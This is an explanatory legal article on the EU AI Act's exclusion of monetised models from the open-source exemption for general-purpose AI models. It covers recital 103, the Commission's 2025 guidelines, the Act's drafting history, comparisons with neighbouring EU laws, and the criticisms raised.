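# The EU AI Act's monetisation exclusion from the open-source exemption

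## The exemption and how the monetisation clause entered the Act, 2021 to 2024

The EU AI Act exempts developers of some openly licensed AI models from certain documentation and representation duties. The exemption does not apply to developers that make money from the model.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended it and adopted it in 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people use, but one chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies build their systems on. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test, under which a model qualifies as general-purpose if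 it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit for measuring training computation) and can generate language, images or video. The duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

The Act's open-source exemption, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), is for general-purpose models that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, and have a free and open-source licence. Such a licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The monetisation exclusion, the rule that a monetised model does not get the exemption, comes from recital 103 rather than from either article. Recitals are numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and guide their interpretation but are not binding. The Commission repeated and elaborated the exclusion in non-binding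 guidelines of 18 July 2025.

### What the exemption removes

Article 53(1) contains four duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in the consolidated text of July 2026:

- Under point (a), a provider must write technical documentation and keep it current. This covers the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and it goes to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) or to a national authority on request.
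- Point (b) is for the benefit of companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. The provider must give them enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- Point (c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a means of recognising and respecting the notices by which rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining.
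- Under point (d), the provider must publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Under Article 54 (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider established outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that acts on its behalf, before it places a model on the market. The representative verifies that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the AI Office.

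The exemption removes the duties in points (a) and (b) and the duty to appoint a representative. Providers still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and they still have a general duty to cooperate with the authorities.

To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. It must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use. The model must not be classed as having systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 54(6) repeats the same conditions. Neither provision mentions price, payment or commercial use. A provider that read only the articles would conclude that it could sell access to its openly licensed model and keep the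 exemption.

### Recitals 102, 103 and 104

Recital 102 addresses which licences qualify for the exemption and why it exists. The Act does not define "open source", and Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm commentary, notes that this leaves the Commission some flexibility in enforcement. The recital partly fills the gap. According to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*, a licence still counts as free and open-source if it requires users to credit the original provider or to distribute the model under the same or comparable terms. The recital also treats models with public weights, architecture and usage information as having "high levels of transparency and openness". On this reasoning, publication provides much of the transparency that documentation would otherwise provide.

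Recital 103 contains the monetisation clause. According to the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, free and open-source AI components include the software, data, models, tools, services and processes of an AI system, and expressly include general-purpose models. This broad definition makes sense because the Act has several open-source exemptions. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists four: two for models, one in Article 2(12) for AI systems and one in Article 25(4) for suppliers to high-risk systems. Recital 103 denies monetised components "the exceptions", in the plural, so it covers the exemption in Article 53(2) without naming it.

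The clearest case in the recital is a component provided "against a price". The next phrase, "or otherwise monetised", introduces a list that is open-ended because it begins with "including".

The list starts with technical support or other services related to the component. These services are examples of monetisation, so an unpaid help forum should not count. But there is no exception for a developer who charges for support only to cover costs. The software platform comes next, and grammatically it is a channel for providing those services, not a separate kind of monetisation.

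Using personal data also counts as monetisation unless the sole purpose is to improve the software's "security, compatibility or interoperability". Using users' conversations to fix a vulnerability falls within this exception, but using them to target advertising or improve the quality of the next model does not. The recital does not specify whose data counts. Read literally, it could cover personal data in the training set, which would disqualify almost every large language model. That is very unlikely to have been the intention, and the phrase comes from older EU texts that concern data about users.

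Transactions between microenterprises are an exception. Under Commission Recommendation 2003/361/EC, a microenterprise has fewer than 10 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet total of no more than €2 million. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added a definition of small and medium-sized enterprises that refers to the same recommendation. Both parties must be microenterprises, so the exception does not cover a five-person laboratory that sells support to a bank. Because the open-source exemption applies to a model rather than to individual sales, one larger customer is probably enough to lose it.

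The recital ends with the statement that making a component available through an open repository is not "in itself" monetisation. A developer can therefore post weights on a public hosting site without losing the exemption, though the words "in itself" mean that posting them as part of a paid offer could still count as monetisation.

Recital 104 explains why the exemption leaves two duties in place, the training summary and the copyright policy. According to the text on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the developer respected copyright. The recital also denies the exemption to models with systemic risk, however open they are. Recitals 102 and 104 both deal with what the public can learn about a model. Recital 103 is the only one of the three with a commercial test, and it gives no reason for that test.

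### Three kinds of supply

Commercial activity also matters earlier, in the definition of "placing on the market". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as making a model available in the EU for the first time, and defines making it available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A provider that charges nothing is therefore still covered by the Act unless it has no commercial activity.

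The result is three different positions for a developer that meets the licence and publication conditions and whose model has no systemic risk.

| Duty | Supply outside any commercial activity | Commercial supply, free of charge and not monetised | Monetised supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream developers | No | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative (providers outside the EU) | No | No | Yes |
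| Copyright policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | No | Yes | Yes |

A hobbyist who posts a model online with no business behind it does not place the model on the market, and so needs no exemption (left-hand column). A company that sells a paid, hosted version of its open model cannot use the exemption (right-hand column). The exemption matters only for releases that are commercial enough to count as placing on the market yet bring in no price, no paid services and no personal data for other uses (middle column). This category is narrow because those are the things that usually make the supply of free software commercial.

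Some models do remain for the exemption to cover. The Commission's *Blue Guide* of 2022, its handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context, judged case by case from factors such as the regularity of supply and the supplier's intentions. On this broad reading, a carmaker whose research division publishes a model to attract recruits, and sells nothing connected with it, acts commercially without monetising the model. A non-profit body that releases models regularly might do so too. If "commercial activity" covered only monetised supply, the middle column would be empty. Every model would be either outside the Act's model rules or excluded from the exemption, and Article 53(2) would have nothing to exempt. EU courts generally avoid readings that leave a provision without effect, which is a good reason to prefer the broad one.

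### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

Neither the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 nor the position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022 had a provision on open-source development, according to *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), an analysis by the European digital policy organisation Open Future.

Parliament introduced the subject when it adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. The European Parliament's legislative record, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, presents the exemption for openly licensed components as a way to boost innovation and support smaller firms. The amendments, which the European Parliament (2024) published in the Official Journal the following January, include recital 12b, the direct predecessor of recital 103. Recital 12b served a different purpose. Its starting position was that developing open-source components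 collaboratively or putting them on open repositories should not count as placing them on the market. It then listed possible signs of commercial activity: a price for the component (except between microenterprises), a price for technical support, a software platform through which the provider monetises other services, and the use of personal data beyond the permitted purposes.

In 2023, then, the list marked the boundary between commercial and non-commercial supply. It could not have limited an exemption for general-purpose models, because Parliament's text contained none. Open Future noted that the text's open-source exemption did not apply to "foundation models", roughly the later general-purpose models, and that the duties for those models applied even under open licences. It found this hard to reconcile with recital 12b, under which posting a model on a repository was not placing it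 on the market. Open Future proposed basic requirements for every foundation model and further ones for models deployed at scale or offered commercially. The final Act is layered in a similar way, though nothing in the texts ties it to this proposal.

Parliament's drafters almost certainly copied the list from the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software products that the European Commission had proposed on 15 September 2022, though Parliament did not cite the proposal. Recital 10 of the proposal lists four possible signs of commercial activity: a price for the product, a price for technical support, a platform on which the manufacturer earns money from other services, and the use of personal data for anything beyond security, compatibility and interoperability. Parliament's recital 12b has the same four signs in the same order, with an identical personal data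 clause, and adds only the microenterprise exception. The personal data clause has an earlier precedent in the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, a consumer law that excludes free software when the consumer pays nothing and the trader processes the consumer's data only for those same three purposes.

The list changed function during the negotiations between Parliament and Council. The negotiations closed on 8 December 2023, and the negotiators spent part of January aligning the recitals with the agreed articles, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a presidency note to the member states' ambassadors dated 26 January. A near-final text leaked on 22 January, according to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024). In the compromise text, the clause appeared as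 recital 60i+1, a number that suggests a late insertion, and its wording was almost identical to that of the present recital 103.

Parliament's list had identified commercial activity, but the compromise used the list to identify monetisation, which led to the loss of an exemption. Parliament had also written that using a repository was not placing on the market, whereas the compromise provided only that it was not in itself monetisation, a much weaker assurance for developers. The compromise changed "a price for technical support services" to "the provision of technical support or other services". It also moved the microenterprise exception, which in Parliament's text had qualified only the charging of a price for the component, to the end of the list, where it can be read as covering every form of monetisation.

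The presidency's note contains no explanation for any of this. Its summary of the deal covers the new duties for general-purpose models, the copyright rules and the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but not the open-source exemption or its limits. All 27 member states endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. According to the chronology of European Sources Online, Parliament approved it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. Recital 60i+1 is recital 103 in the published Act.

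### Commercial open-source software in two neighbouring laws

The AI Act kept most of the 2022 list, but the negotiators on the Cyber Resilience Act rewrote theirs. *Free and Open in the Latest Draft of the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Mitchell, 2024) reproduces the draft of 20 December 2023, in which charging for support is a sign of commercial activity only when the charge exceeds actual costs. In the final version, personal data counts as a sign of commercial activity when the manufacturer makes its processing a condition of use. Donations count only if they exceed the costs of the product and the recipient seeks a profit. OpenForum Europe (2023), a Brussels organisation that promotes open technology, welcomed two other clarifications: supplying free software that the manufacturer does not monetise is not a commercial activity, and how its development was financed is irrelevant.

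Recital 103 of the AI Act has none of these refinements. A developer who sells support at cost can stay outside the Cyber Resilience Act and still, on the wording of recital 103, have monetised an AI model. The Cyber Resilience Act also treats unmonetised supply of free software as the same thing as non-commercial supply, whereas the AI Act has a middle category of supply that is commercial but not monetised. Treating the two as the same under the AI Act would leave the exemption in Article 53(2) with no effect.

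Commercial supply has larger consequences under the Cyber Resilience Act, however. The European Commission explains that the Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A manufacturer that starts supplying its software commercially goes from no duties to the full set, whereas a provider that monetises an open AI model takes on two documentation duties, and perhaps has to appoint a representative, on top of the duties it already had. The Cyber Resilience Act also sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", which support the development of free software for commercial use without being its manufacturer. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* gives hosting source code and collaborative development platforms as examples of such support. The AI Act has no equivalent category for foundations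 that look after open models.

The 2024 Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the recitals, supplying software in exchange for a price or personal data is commercial, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds non-commercial free software into a product it sells can be liable for a defect in that software, but the software's original developer is not.

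In both laws, the recitals on money interpret a phrase in the binding text, "in the course of a commercial activity". Article 53(2) of the AI Act has no such phrase for recital 103 to interpret.

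## What counts as monetisation: the Commission's draft and final guidance of 2025

Recital 103 gives examples of monetisation but does not define it. The Commission's interpretation matters because the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It published a draft interpretation in April 2025 and a final one in July. The two differ on whether a developer that gives its model away and sells optional support for it is monetising the model.

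### The April 2025 consultation paper

The AI Office consulted the public on the planned guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The European Commission's working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, did not commit the Commission to a final position. Open Future's *European Commission clarifies conditions for benefiting from exceptions for open source GPAI* drew attention to Section 3.3.2, which set out the conditions for the open-source exemption.

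The paper treated the absence of payment as part of the meaning of "free and open-source". On this reading, a developer had to allow free access, use, modification and distribution, and also provide the model, "along with its associated services", without monetary compensation. A developer that published its weights under a permissive licence would have lost the exemption if it sold support contracts, even optional ones, or charged for a hosted version.

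This approach had the legal advantage of tying the exclusion to the binding text, since Article 53(2) requires a "free and open-source licence". But the link is weak, because "free" in this phrase traditionally refers to the freedom to use and change software, not to its price. A licence also governs what users may do with a model, not what else the developer sells.

The European Commission's draft limited the personal data clause to data collected from the use of the model or its accompanying services, which excludes personal data in the training set.

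### Paragraphs 85 to 89 of the final guidelines

The Commission presented a revised version to the member states on 30 June and published the final text on 18 July. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two public versions and found that the Commission's position had changed on several points. The treatment of paid services is one of the clearest changes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) drop the phrase about associated services and cover monetisation under its own heading. A footnote explains why the Commission raised the compute threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 FLOP in the draft to 10^23, but the section on open-source models gives no reason for the new approach to paid services.

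Paragraph 85 states the principle: the provider should not require monetary compensation in exchange for access, use, modification and distribution of the model. It adds that monetisation includes other strategies besides charging a price. Paragraph 86 then lists four scenarios that the Commission considers monetisation:

- **Dual licensing.** The provider allows free academic use but requires payment for commercial use, or for use above a certain scale.
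- **Paid services that the model depends on.** The provider charges for technical support or another service that is inseparable from the model or its security, so that nobody can reach or run the model without paying for it. Weights that run only with the provider's paid software would be an example.
- **Compulsory purchases.** Users must buy support, training and maintenance before they can access the model.
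- **Exclusive paid hosting.** The model is available only on the provider's own platform or website, and users must pay to access it. The Commission includes platforms that are free to enter but show users paid advertisements.

"Dual licensing" has a second meaning in the software industry. Many companies offer a program free to everyone under a licence that requires modified versions to stay open, and sell a separate licence to customers who want to keep their modifications closed. Paragraph 86 probably does not cover this arrangement, since commercial users can still use the free version. Paragraph 80 also allows licences that require redistribution under the same terms.

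Paragraph 88 describes what the Commission would not consider monetisation. A provider may offer paid services with the model if they are purely optional and do not affect the model's usability or free use. It may also sell support and other products alongside the model, as long as nobody has to buy them and free and open access to the model remains guaranteed. The Commission's examples are premium versions with advanced features, additional tools, update systems, extensions and plug-ins.

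These examples imply a working test of whether anyone can obtain the released model and use it for any purpose without paying money, viewing advertisements or handing over personal data. The personal data condition comes from a separate rule in paragraph 87. The Commission does not word the test this way, but it fits every example in paragraphs 86 and 88.

The test depends on the terms on which people get the model, not on the provider's income. A company that earns millions from a hosted version of its model passes if the same weights are free to download under an open licence, while a small laboratory that charges €50 for commercial use fails. Read literally, recital 103 would deny the first company the exemption too, because hosting is a paid service related to the model. The guidelines therefore treat much more commercial supply as unmonetised than the recital suggests.

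In its AI Act Service Desk FAQ, the European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model. A free, open version and a closed premium version can therefore be the same model in law. Paragraph 88 of the guidelines lets the provider keep the exemption while selling the premium version, but the guidelines' section on open-source models does not address whether the provider must document that version. The provider probably should, because the exemption rests partly on the transparency that comes from publishing a model, which a closed version lacks.

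### Personal data and user verification

The Commission does not accept that personal data can be monetised, so it deals with such data separately. It reasons that data protection is a fundamental right and that personal data therefore cannot be a commodity (paragraph 87). But if access to the model, or its use, modification or redistribution, requires the processing of personal data, the Commission treats this in the same way as monetisation. The only exception is processing that is strictly limited to the security of the model and brings no commercial or financial gain.

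Read literally, this would exclude almost every model on the internet from the exemption. A server that delivers a file must process the recipient's IP address, which EU law often treats as personal data, and delivering a file is not a security purpose. The Commission is very unlikely to have meant this. The rule makes more sense if it covers only data that users must provide to get or use the model.

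Access must be open to anyone interested, without payment or other restrictions, but in paragraph 79 the European Commission allows reasonable safety and security measures, including user verification. These measures must not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

Verification normally involves personal data, so a provider has to satisfy both paragraphs. If it uses names and email addresses only to keep out people it has banned for misuse, it should keep the exemption. If it also passes the addresses to its sales team, it has a commercial purpose and loses the exemption. A provider that requires users to name their employer so that it can compile adoption statistics also risks losing the exemption, even if it earns nothing from the figures, because compiling statistics is not a security purpose.

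Paragraph 79 refers to "safety and security measures", while the exception in paragraph 87 mentions only "the security of the model". Read narrowly, that phrase means protecting the model from theft or tampering, which has little relevance when anyone may copy the weights. The exception must also cover checks against dangerous use if paragraph 79 is to have much practical effect. Even then, verification controls only the first download, because the licence must let each recipient pass the model on.

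### How the guidelines differ from recital 103

The table shows whether each arrangement counts as monetisation under the three texts. It assumes that the parties are not both microenterprises.

| Arrangement | Recital 103, read literally | April 2025 paper | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for commercial use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optional paid support | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paid hosting alongside a free download | Yes | Yes | No |
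| Advertisements on the only site offering the model | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Compulsory data collection, used only for security | No | No | No, if there is no financial gain |
| Compulsory data collection, used only for compatibility | No | No | Yes |
| Optional data collection, used to train the next model | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The guidelines are more lenient than the recital on paid services. The recital counts a paid service as monetisation if it is "related to" the component, whereas paragraph 86 counts it only if the model is unusable or inaccessible without it. The Commission could defend this by pointing out that the recital concerns components monetised "through" the provision of support, so support matters only when the provider uses it to charge for the model. This reading is strained, since the recital does not say that the support must be compulsory. The Commission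 has a better argument in the exemption's purpose, because an optional support contract does not make published weights less transparent.

The guidelines are stricter than the recital on personal data. The recital exempts processing that improves security, compatibility or interoperability, whereas paragraph 87 exempts only processing that improves security, and only if there is no commercial or financial gain. A provider that requires crash reports containing personal data, and uses them only to make its model work with more hardware, satisfies the recital but not the guidelines.

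The guidelines are more lenient on data in another respect, though. The recital covers any use of personal data for other purposes, while paragraph 87 applies only when accessing, using, modifying or redistributing the model requires the processing. A company might publish its weights, run a free chatbot and train its next model on the chatbot's conversations. People can download the weights without giving the company any data, so paragraph 87 probably does not apply. The April paper would have excluded this company from the exemption because the paper counted data from "accompanying services".

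The April paper applied the microenterprise exception to support, other services and personal data, but left unclear whether it covered charging a price for the model. Under paragraph 89 of the final guidance, no transaction between microenterprises counts as monetisation.

The European Commission states that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, after assessing each case individually. A provider that sells optional support can therefore expect the Commission to respect its exemption, but cannot be certain that the Court would agree. The Court might read recital 103 more strictly than the Commission does, or decide that a recital cannot add a condition that Article 53(2) lacks.

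### The separate licence test

A model that passes the monetisation test can still fail the licence test in paragraphs 76 to 84. The licence must grant every right that Article 53(2) lists, though it may include the conditions that recital 102 accepts. In the final guidelines, the European Commission also allows licences to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, which was not in the April paper. These restrictions must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

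Paragraph 83 gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- a requirement for an additional licence above a certain number of users
- a requirement for separate commercial licences for specific uses

These terms disqualify the licence whether or not the provider receives any money. A research institute that releases a model for non-commercial use and earns nothing from it has not monetised the model, but its licence still fails because it does not let everyone use the model. A licence with a user threshold also fails, even if the company promises to grant the additional licence free of charge, because users above the threshold would still need permission. In both cases the provider has to change the licence to qualify for the exemption.

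The licence and monetisation tests overlap considerably. Dual licensing as described in paragraph 86 already fails the licence test, because commercial users do not have the same rights as academic ones. Compulsory support contracts and paid hosting platforms with no free alternative conflict with paragraph 79, which requires access without payment. The monetisation test adds to the licence test mainly in three situations: advertising on the only site that offers the model, compulsory collection of personal data, and models that anyone can download but that do not work without a paid service.

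The overlap also reduces the value of the microenterprise exception. If a five-person company charges another small company for a copy of its model, paragraph 89 does not count the charge as monetisation. But paragraph 79 still requires free access for anyone interested and makes no exception for small companies. Either the microenterprise exception has very little practical effect, or paragraph 79 contains an unstated exception for the same transactions. The Commission has not explained which it intends.

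### Changes since July 2025

The Commission does not appear to have changed its position on monetisation since it published the guidelines. Its *General FAQ* says the exemption requires a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution "without monetisation". An April 2026 version of the Service Desk FAQ has the same condition and refers readers to the guidelines for details. Both FAQs combine the two tests again, much as the April 2025 paper did, but neither brings back the rule on associated services. The Commission also promises in the Service Desk FAQ to review the guidelines regularly and update them as appropriate.

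The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, published in the months before enforcement began in August 2026, reports that the AI Office had released an FAQ on general-purpose models that covers open-source obligations, but mentions no new rule on monetisation. The July 2026 amendments to the Act left the exemption in Article 53(2) in place.

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, according to its publication page, European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's account dated 30 July 2026, gives the publication date as 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another. These 2026 dates are almost certainly mistakes, because the account describes the same 10^23 FLOP threshold and open-source exemption as the 2025 text, and the Commission's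 policy page, European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions no revised edition. Paragraphs 85 to 89 of the 2025 text remain the Commission's detailed statement on monetisation.

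## Objections to the exclusion and the replies to them, 2023 to 2026

Some critics think the monetisation exclusion is too strict, while others think the exemption is too easy to claim. Much of the criticism predates the July 2025 guidelines, which partly addressed it by allowing optional paid services.

### Open source and commerce

Open source has always allowed commercial use. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves software licences, maintains the standard definition of the term, *The Open Source Definition* (2006). Two of its ten criteria concern commerce. Under criterion 1, a licence may not stop anyone from selling the software as part of a larger collection, or demand a royalty on such sales. Under criterion 6, a licence may not restrict use in any field of endeavour, such as business. The organisation explains in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) that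 the main purpose of criterion 6 is to prevent licence terms that keep open source out of commercial use.

Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, contrasts recital 103 with this tradition. She adds that the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, takes "free" to mean freedom and accepts the sale of free software. She finds it unclear why a model should lose its privileges just because it is used commercially. However, the exclusion depends on how the provider supplies the model, so a bank can use an exempt model to make money without affecting the provider's exemption.

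The usual defence is that the Act sets a condition for regulatory relief and does not define open source for any other purpose, so a company that sells its model can still call it open source. Kazeeva herself accepts that the Act does not explicitly remove monetised models from the category of free and open-source models. Lawmakers can also limit relief to some open models, as they did by excluding those with systemic risk.

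This defence shows that the exclusion is compatible with the ordinary meaning of open source, but does not justify the exclusion. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives two reasons for the exemption: open models contribute to research and innovation, and publication makes them transparent. Neither depends on whether the developer earns money, so Kazeeva's question is still a good one.

The guidelines have made the disagreement much smaller in practice, because a developer can sell optional services and keep the exemption. A developer that charges for the model itself loses the exemption, even though open-source principles allow such charges. Most developers lose little from this restriction, because an open licence lets the first buyer give copies away.

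The guidelines differ more from the Open Source Definition on restrictions of use. *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* describes the Open Source Initiative's objections to early drafts of the Code of Practice, voluntary rules that help providers comply with the Act. Those drafts required acceptable-use policies, which the organisation considered incompatible with criterion 6 of the Definition. The March 2025 draft made the policies optional, but the guidelines still accept licences with proportionate safety restrictions. A developer that bans dangerous uses of its model could therefore qualify for the exemption with a licence that fails the Definition.

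### Companies that fund open models

Training a general-purpose model is expensive, and a company that gives one away has to recover the cost somehow. If every way of recovering it counts as monetisation, the exclusion penalises the companies that fund open models.

During the 2023 negotiations, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future set out a position on open-source AI in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Parliament's text at the time exempted open-source components supplied outside a commercial transaction. The six organisations called its provisions on such components helpful and did not object to a commercial test.

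They objected to Parliament's proposed duties for foundation models, which would have applied to volunteer projects as well as companies. A quality management system, for example, would have required staff who knew both the law and the technology. It was also unclear who in a loose collaboration would keep the documentation for ten years. EleutherAI had itself been a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

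Like Open Future's separate proposal, their alternative placed basic duties on every foundation model and heavier ones only on models that were commercially deployed or exceeded a threshold. The basic duties included technical documentation, so the final Act is more lenient towards unmonetised open models on the market. But the six also wanted developers to be able to post components on public repositories without coming under the Act, and the final text contains no such general assurance.

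Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (March 2024) that a company would lose the benefit of an exemption if it sold technical support or covered its costs with targeted advertisements. He was discussing the exemption for AI systems, but recital 103 applies to general-purpose models too. He also wrote that there was no reason for the rules to "favor or penalize open-source business models". This principle counts against both the exclusion and the exemption itself, because the exemption favours companies that publish their models over those that do not. Castro was more worried about decentralised projects with no company behind them, which are the least likely to have revenue.

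One answer is that a firm earning money from a model can afford to document it. The six organisations' paper lends this some support by describing detailed documentation as necessary for any successful open-source project. But revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can afford. The exclusion has no minimum revenue, and the exception for microenterprises covers only transactions between them. A university spin-off that earns a few small licence fees could lose the exemption while running at a large loss.

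The other reply, that the guidelines now allow optional services, is much more persuasive because it removes the problem for the business models Castro had in mind when he mentioned paid support. But it also undermines the argument about affordability. A company that earns a lot from hosting its open model can easily pay for documentation, yet the guidelines let it keep the exemption. If the exclusion were meant to make those who can pay comply in full, the Commission's interpretation would defeat that purpose.

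The objection still applies to developers that fund open models by charging large commercial users. They have to find another source of income or accept the full duties. But removing the exclusion would not help them, because their licences would also fail the Act's separate licence test.

### Whether a recital can withhold the exemption

A provider that lost the exemption could argue that the exclusion has no legal basis, because a recital cannot add a condition that the legislature left out of the articles. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) list the conditions for the exemption, and none of them prohibits monetisation.

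Two judgments of the Court of Justice support the provider. *Nilsson & Ors* (1998) arose from a Swedish prosecution for inseminating cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed that the Swedish authorities believed had a genetic defect. An EU directive barred member states from restricting the use of bulls that another member state had accepted after set tests. But one of its recitals stated that "any impairment of the pedigree must be avoided", and the Swedish court asked whether this permitted national exceptions. The Court ruled that it did not, because a preamble has no binding legal force and nobody can rely on it to depart from the actual provisions.

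*Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) is a closer parallel because it concerned a benefit that an authority wanted to withhold. A German company received an EU export refund for cheese it sent to Yugoslavia, but the customs office later demanded the money back because the cheese was meant for processing. According to a recital in the regulation that set the refunds, their level was calculated for cheese "intended for direct consumption". The Court held that this recital could not exclude the company. Cheese for processing could qualify if it fell under one of the regulation's product codes, and the national court had to decide whether it did.

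The same judgment also contains the Commission's best argument. The Court stated that a preamble cannot support an interpretation "clearly contrary" to the wording of a provision, which implies that it can help interpret open wording. Even in *Nilsson*, the Court read the recital together with the directive and found no contradiction, because the directive protected the pedigree through the prescribed tests. The Commission could argue that Article 53(2) leaves "free and open-source licence" undefined and that recital 103 clarifies it. Recital 103 is also more explicit on the disputed point than the cheese recital, which expressly ruled out refunds for cheese below a minimum value but not for cheese meant for processing. EU courts also usually interpret exceptions to general duties narrowly.

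The provider's argument is still stronger when its revenue comes from something outside the licence. If two companies release models under identical licences and only one sells support, either both licences are free and open-source or neither is, so a rule that treats the companies differently must be adding a condition. The word "free" does not help the Commission much either. The French version of the Act uses "libre", which refers to liberty, rather than "gratuit", which means free of charge, and all language versions have equal authority.

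The Commission's position is also hard to defend consistently. Its defenders answer the complaint that open source has always allowed commerce by saying that recital 103 does not change the meaning of open source. But they also have to say that the recital explains what Article 53(2) means by open source, in order to give the recital a basis in that article.

The Commission could probably justify most of its list of monetisation scenarios without the recital. A model whose provider charges for access or for commercial use already fails the licence test in Article 53(2), and a model that works only with a paid service is arguably not publicly available in any useful sense. The rules on advertising and personal data would be harder to justify, because someone who sees an advertisement or enters an email address can still obtain the weights under an open licence. The Commission would have to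 argue that weights offered on these terms are not "publicly available".

Only the Court can settle the matter, most likely when a provider challenges a fine or another Commission decision. A provider that sells optional services has no reason to bring such a case while the guidelines protect it. A provider that the guidelines exclude from the exemption is more likely to sue, and the Court might then decide the case on the wording of the article without ruling on how far recital 103 reaches.

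### Uncertainty about the test

Developers need to know before a release whether they will have the exemption. In April 2025, three months before the guidelines, Linux Foundation Europe advised developers that the exemptions should not apply if they monetised their models. It quoted the recital's assurance that sharing through open repositories is not in itself monetisation, but did not explain what is. It did not complain that the rule was vague, but its advice would not have helped a developer that sold support work out whether it had the exemption.

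*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide published on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face on 4 August 2025, lists the absence of monetisation as one of three conditions for the exemption. It notes that the boundaries depend on the other ways of making money around the release. The main uncertainty it identifies is the scope of "commercial activity", which determines whether the Act's model rules apply at all and which it calls "a somewhat open question". The guide suggests that unmonetised free software might fall outside commercial activity, as it does under the Cyber Resilience Act. That reading would reassure developers, but it would leave the exemption with no models to cover, because any model that met the no-monetisation condition would already be outside the rules.

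The guide also shows how easily the personal data rule can be misread. One passage correctly says that collecting user data "as a condition of access" is incompatible with the exemption. Another leaves out that condition and counts the provider's receipt or processing of personal data as monetisation. A developer who read only the second passage might shut down an optional chatbot unnecessarily.

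Kazeeva also predicts that providers will be unsure whether they qualify. She expects this to encourage "openish" models, a word the lawyer Kate Downing had used in the title of a February 2024 essay on the Act. But most of the uncertainty she identifies is about what counts as an open licence and how much information a developer must publish. Her discussion of monetisation relies on recital 103 and does not consider the guidelines' allowance for optional services.

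The guidelines have removed much of the uncertainty about what counts as monetisation, but at least two difficulties remain, the first of which concerns updates. Paragraph 88 allows a provider to sell "update systems", while paragraph 86 treats a paid service as monetisation if it is inseparable from the model's security and the model would not work or be accessible without it. A company that charges to fix a serious security flaw could argue that paragraph 88 applies because the model still runs without the fix, and the Commission could reply that nobody can use the unfixed model responsibly.

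The other difficulty concerns paragraph 86, which covers a model available only on the provider's own paid or advertising-funded site. An open licence allows any user to upload a copy elsewhere. If someone does, the model is no longer exclusive to that site, and the guidelines do not address whether the provider then gains the exemption.

These problems affect unusual releases. A developer that publishes a model's weights in a public repository under a permissive licence, asks for no personal data and sells its other products separately can be fairly confident that the Commission will not consider the model monetised. A developer that is unsure can ask the AI Office, which has invited providers to contact it about compliance.

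### Whether the exemption is too easy to claim

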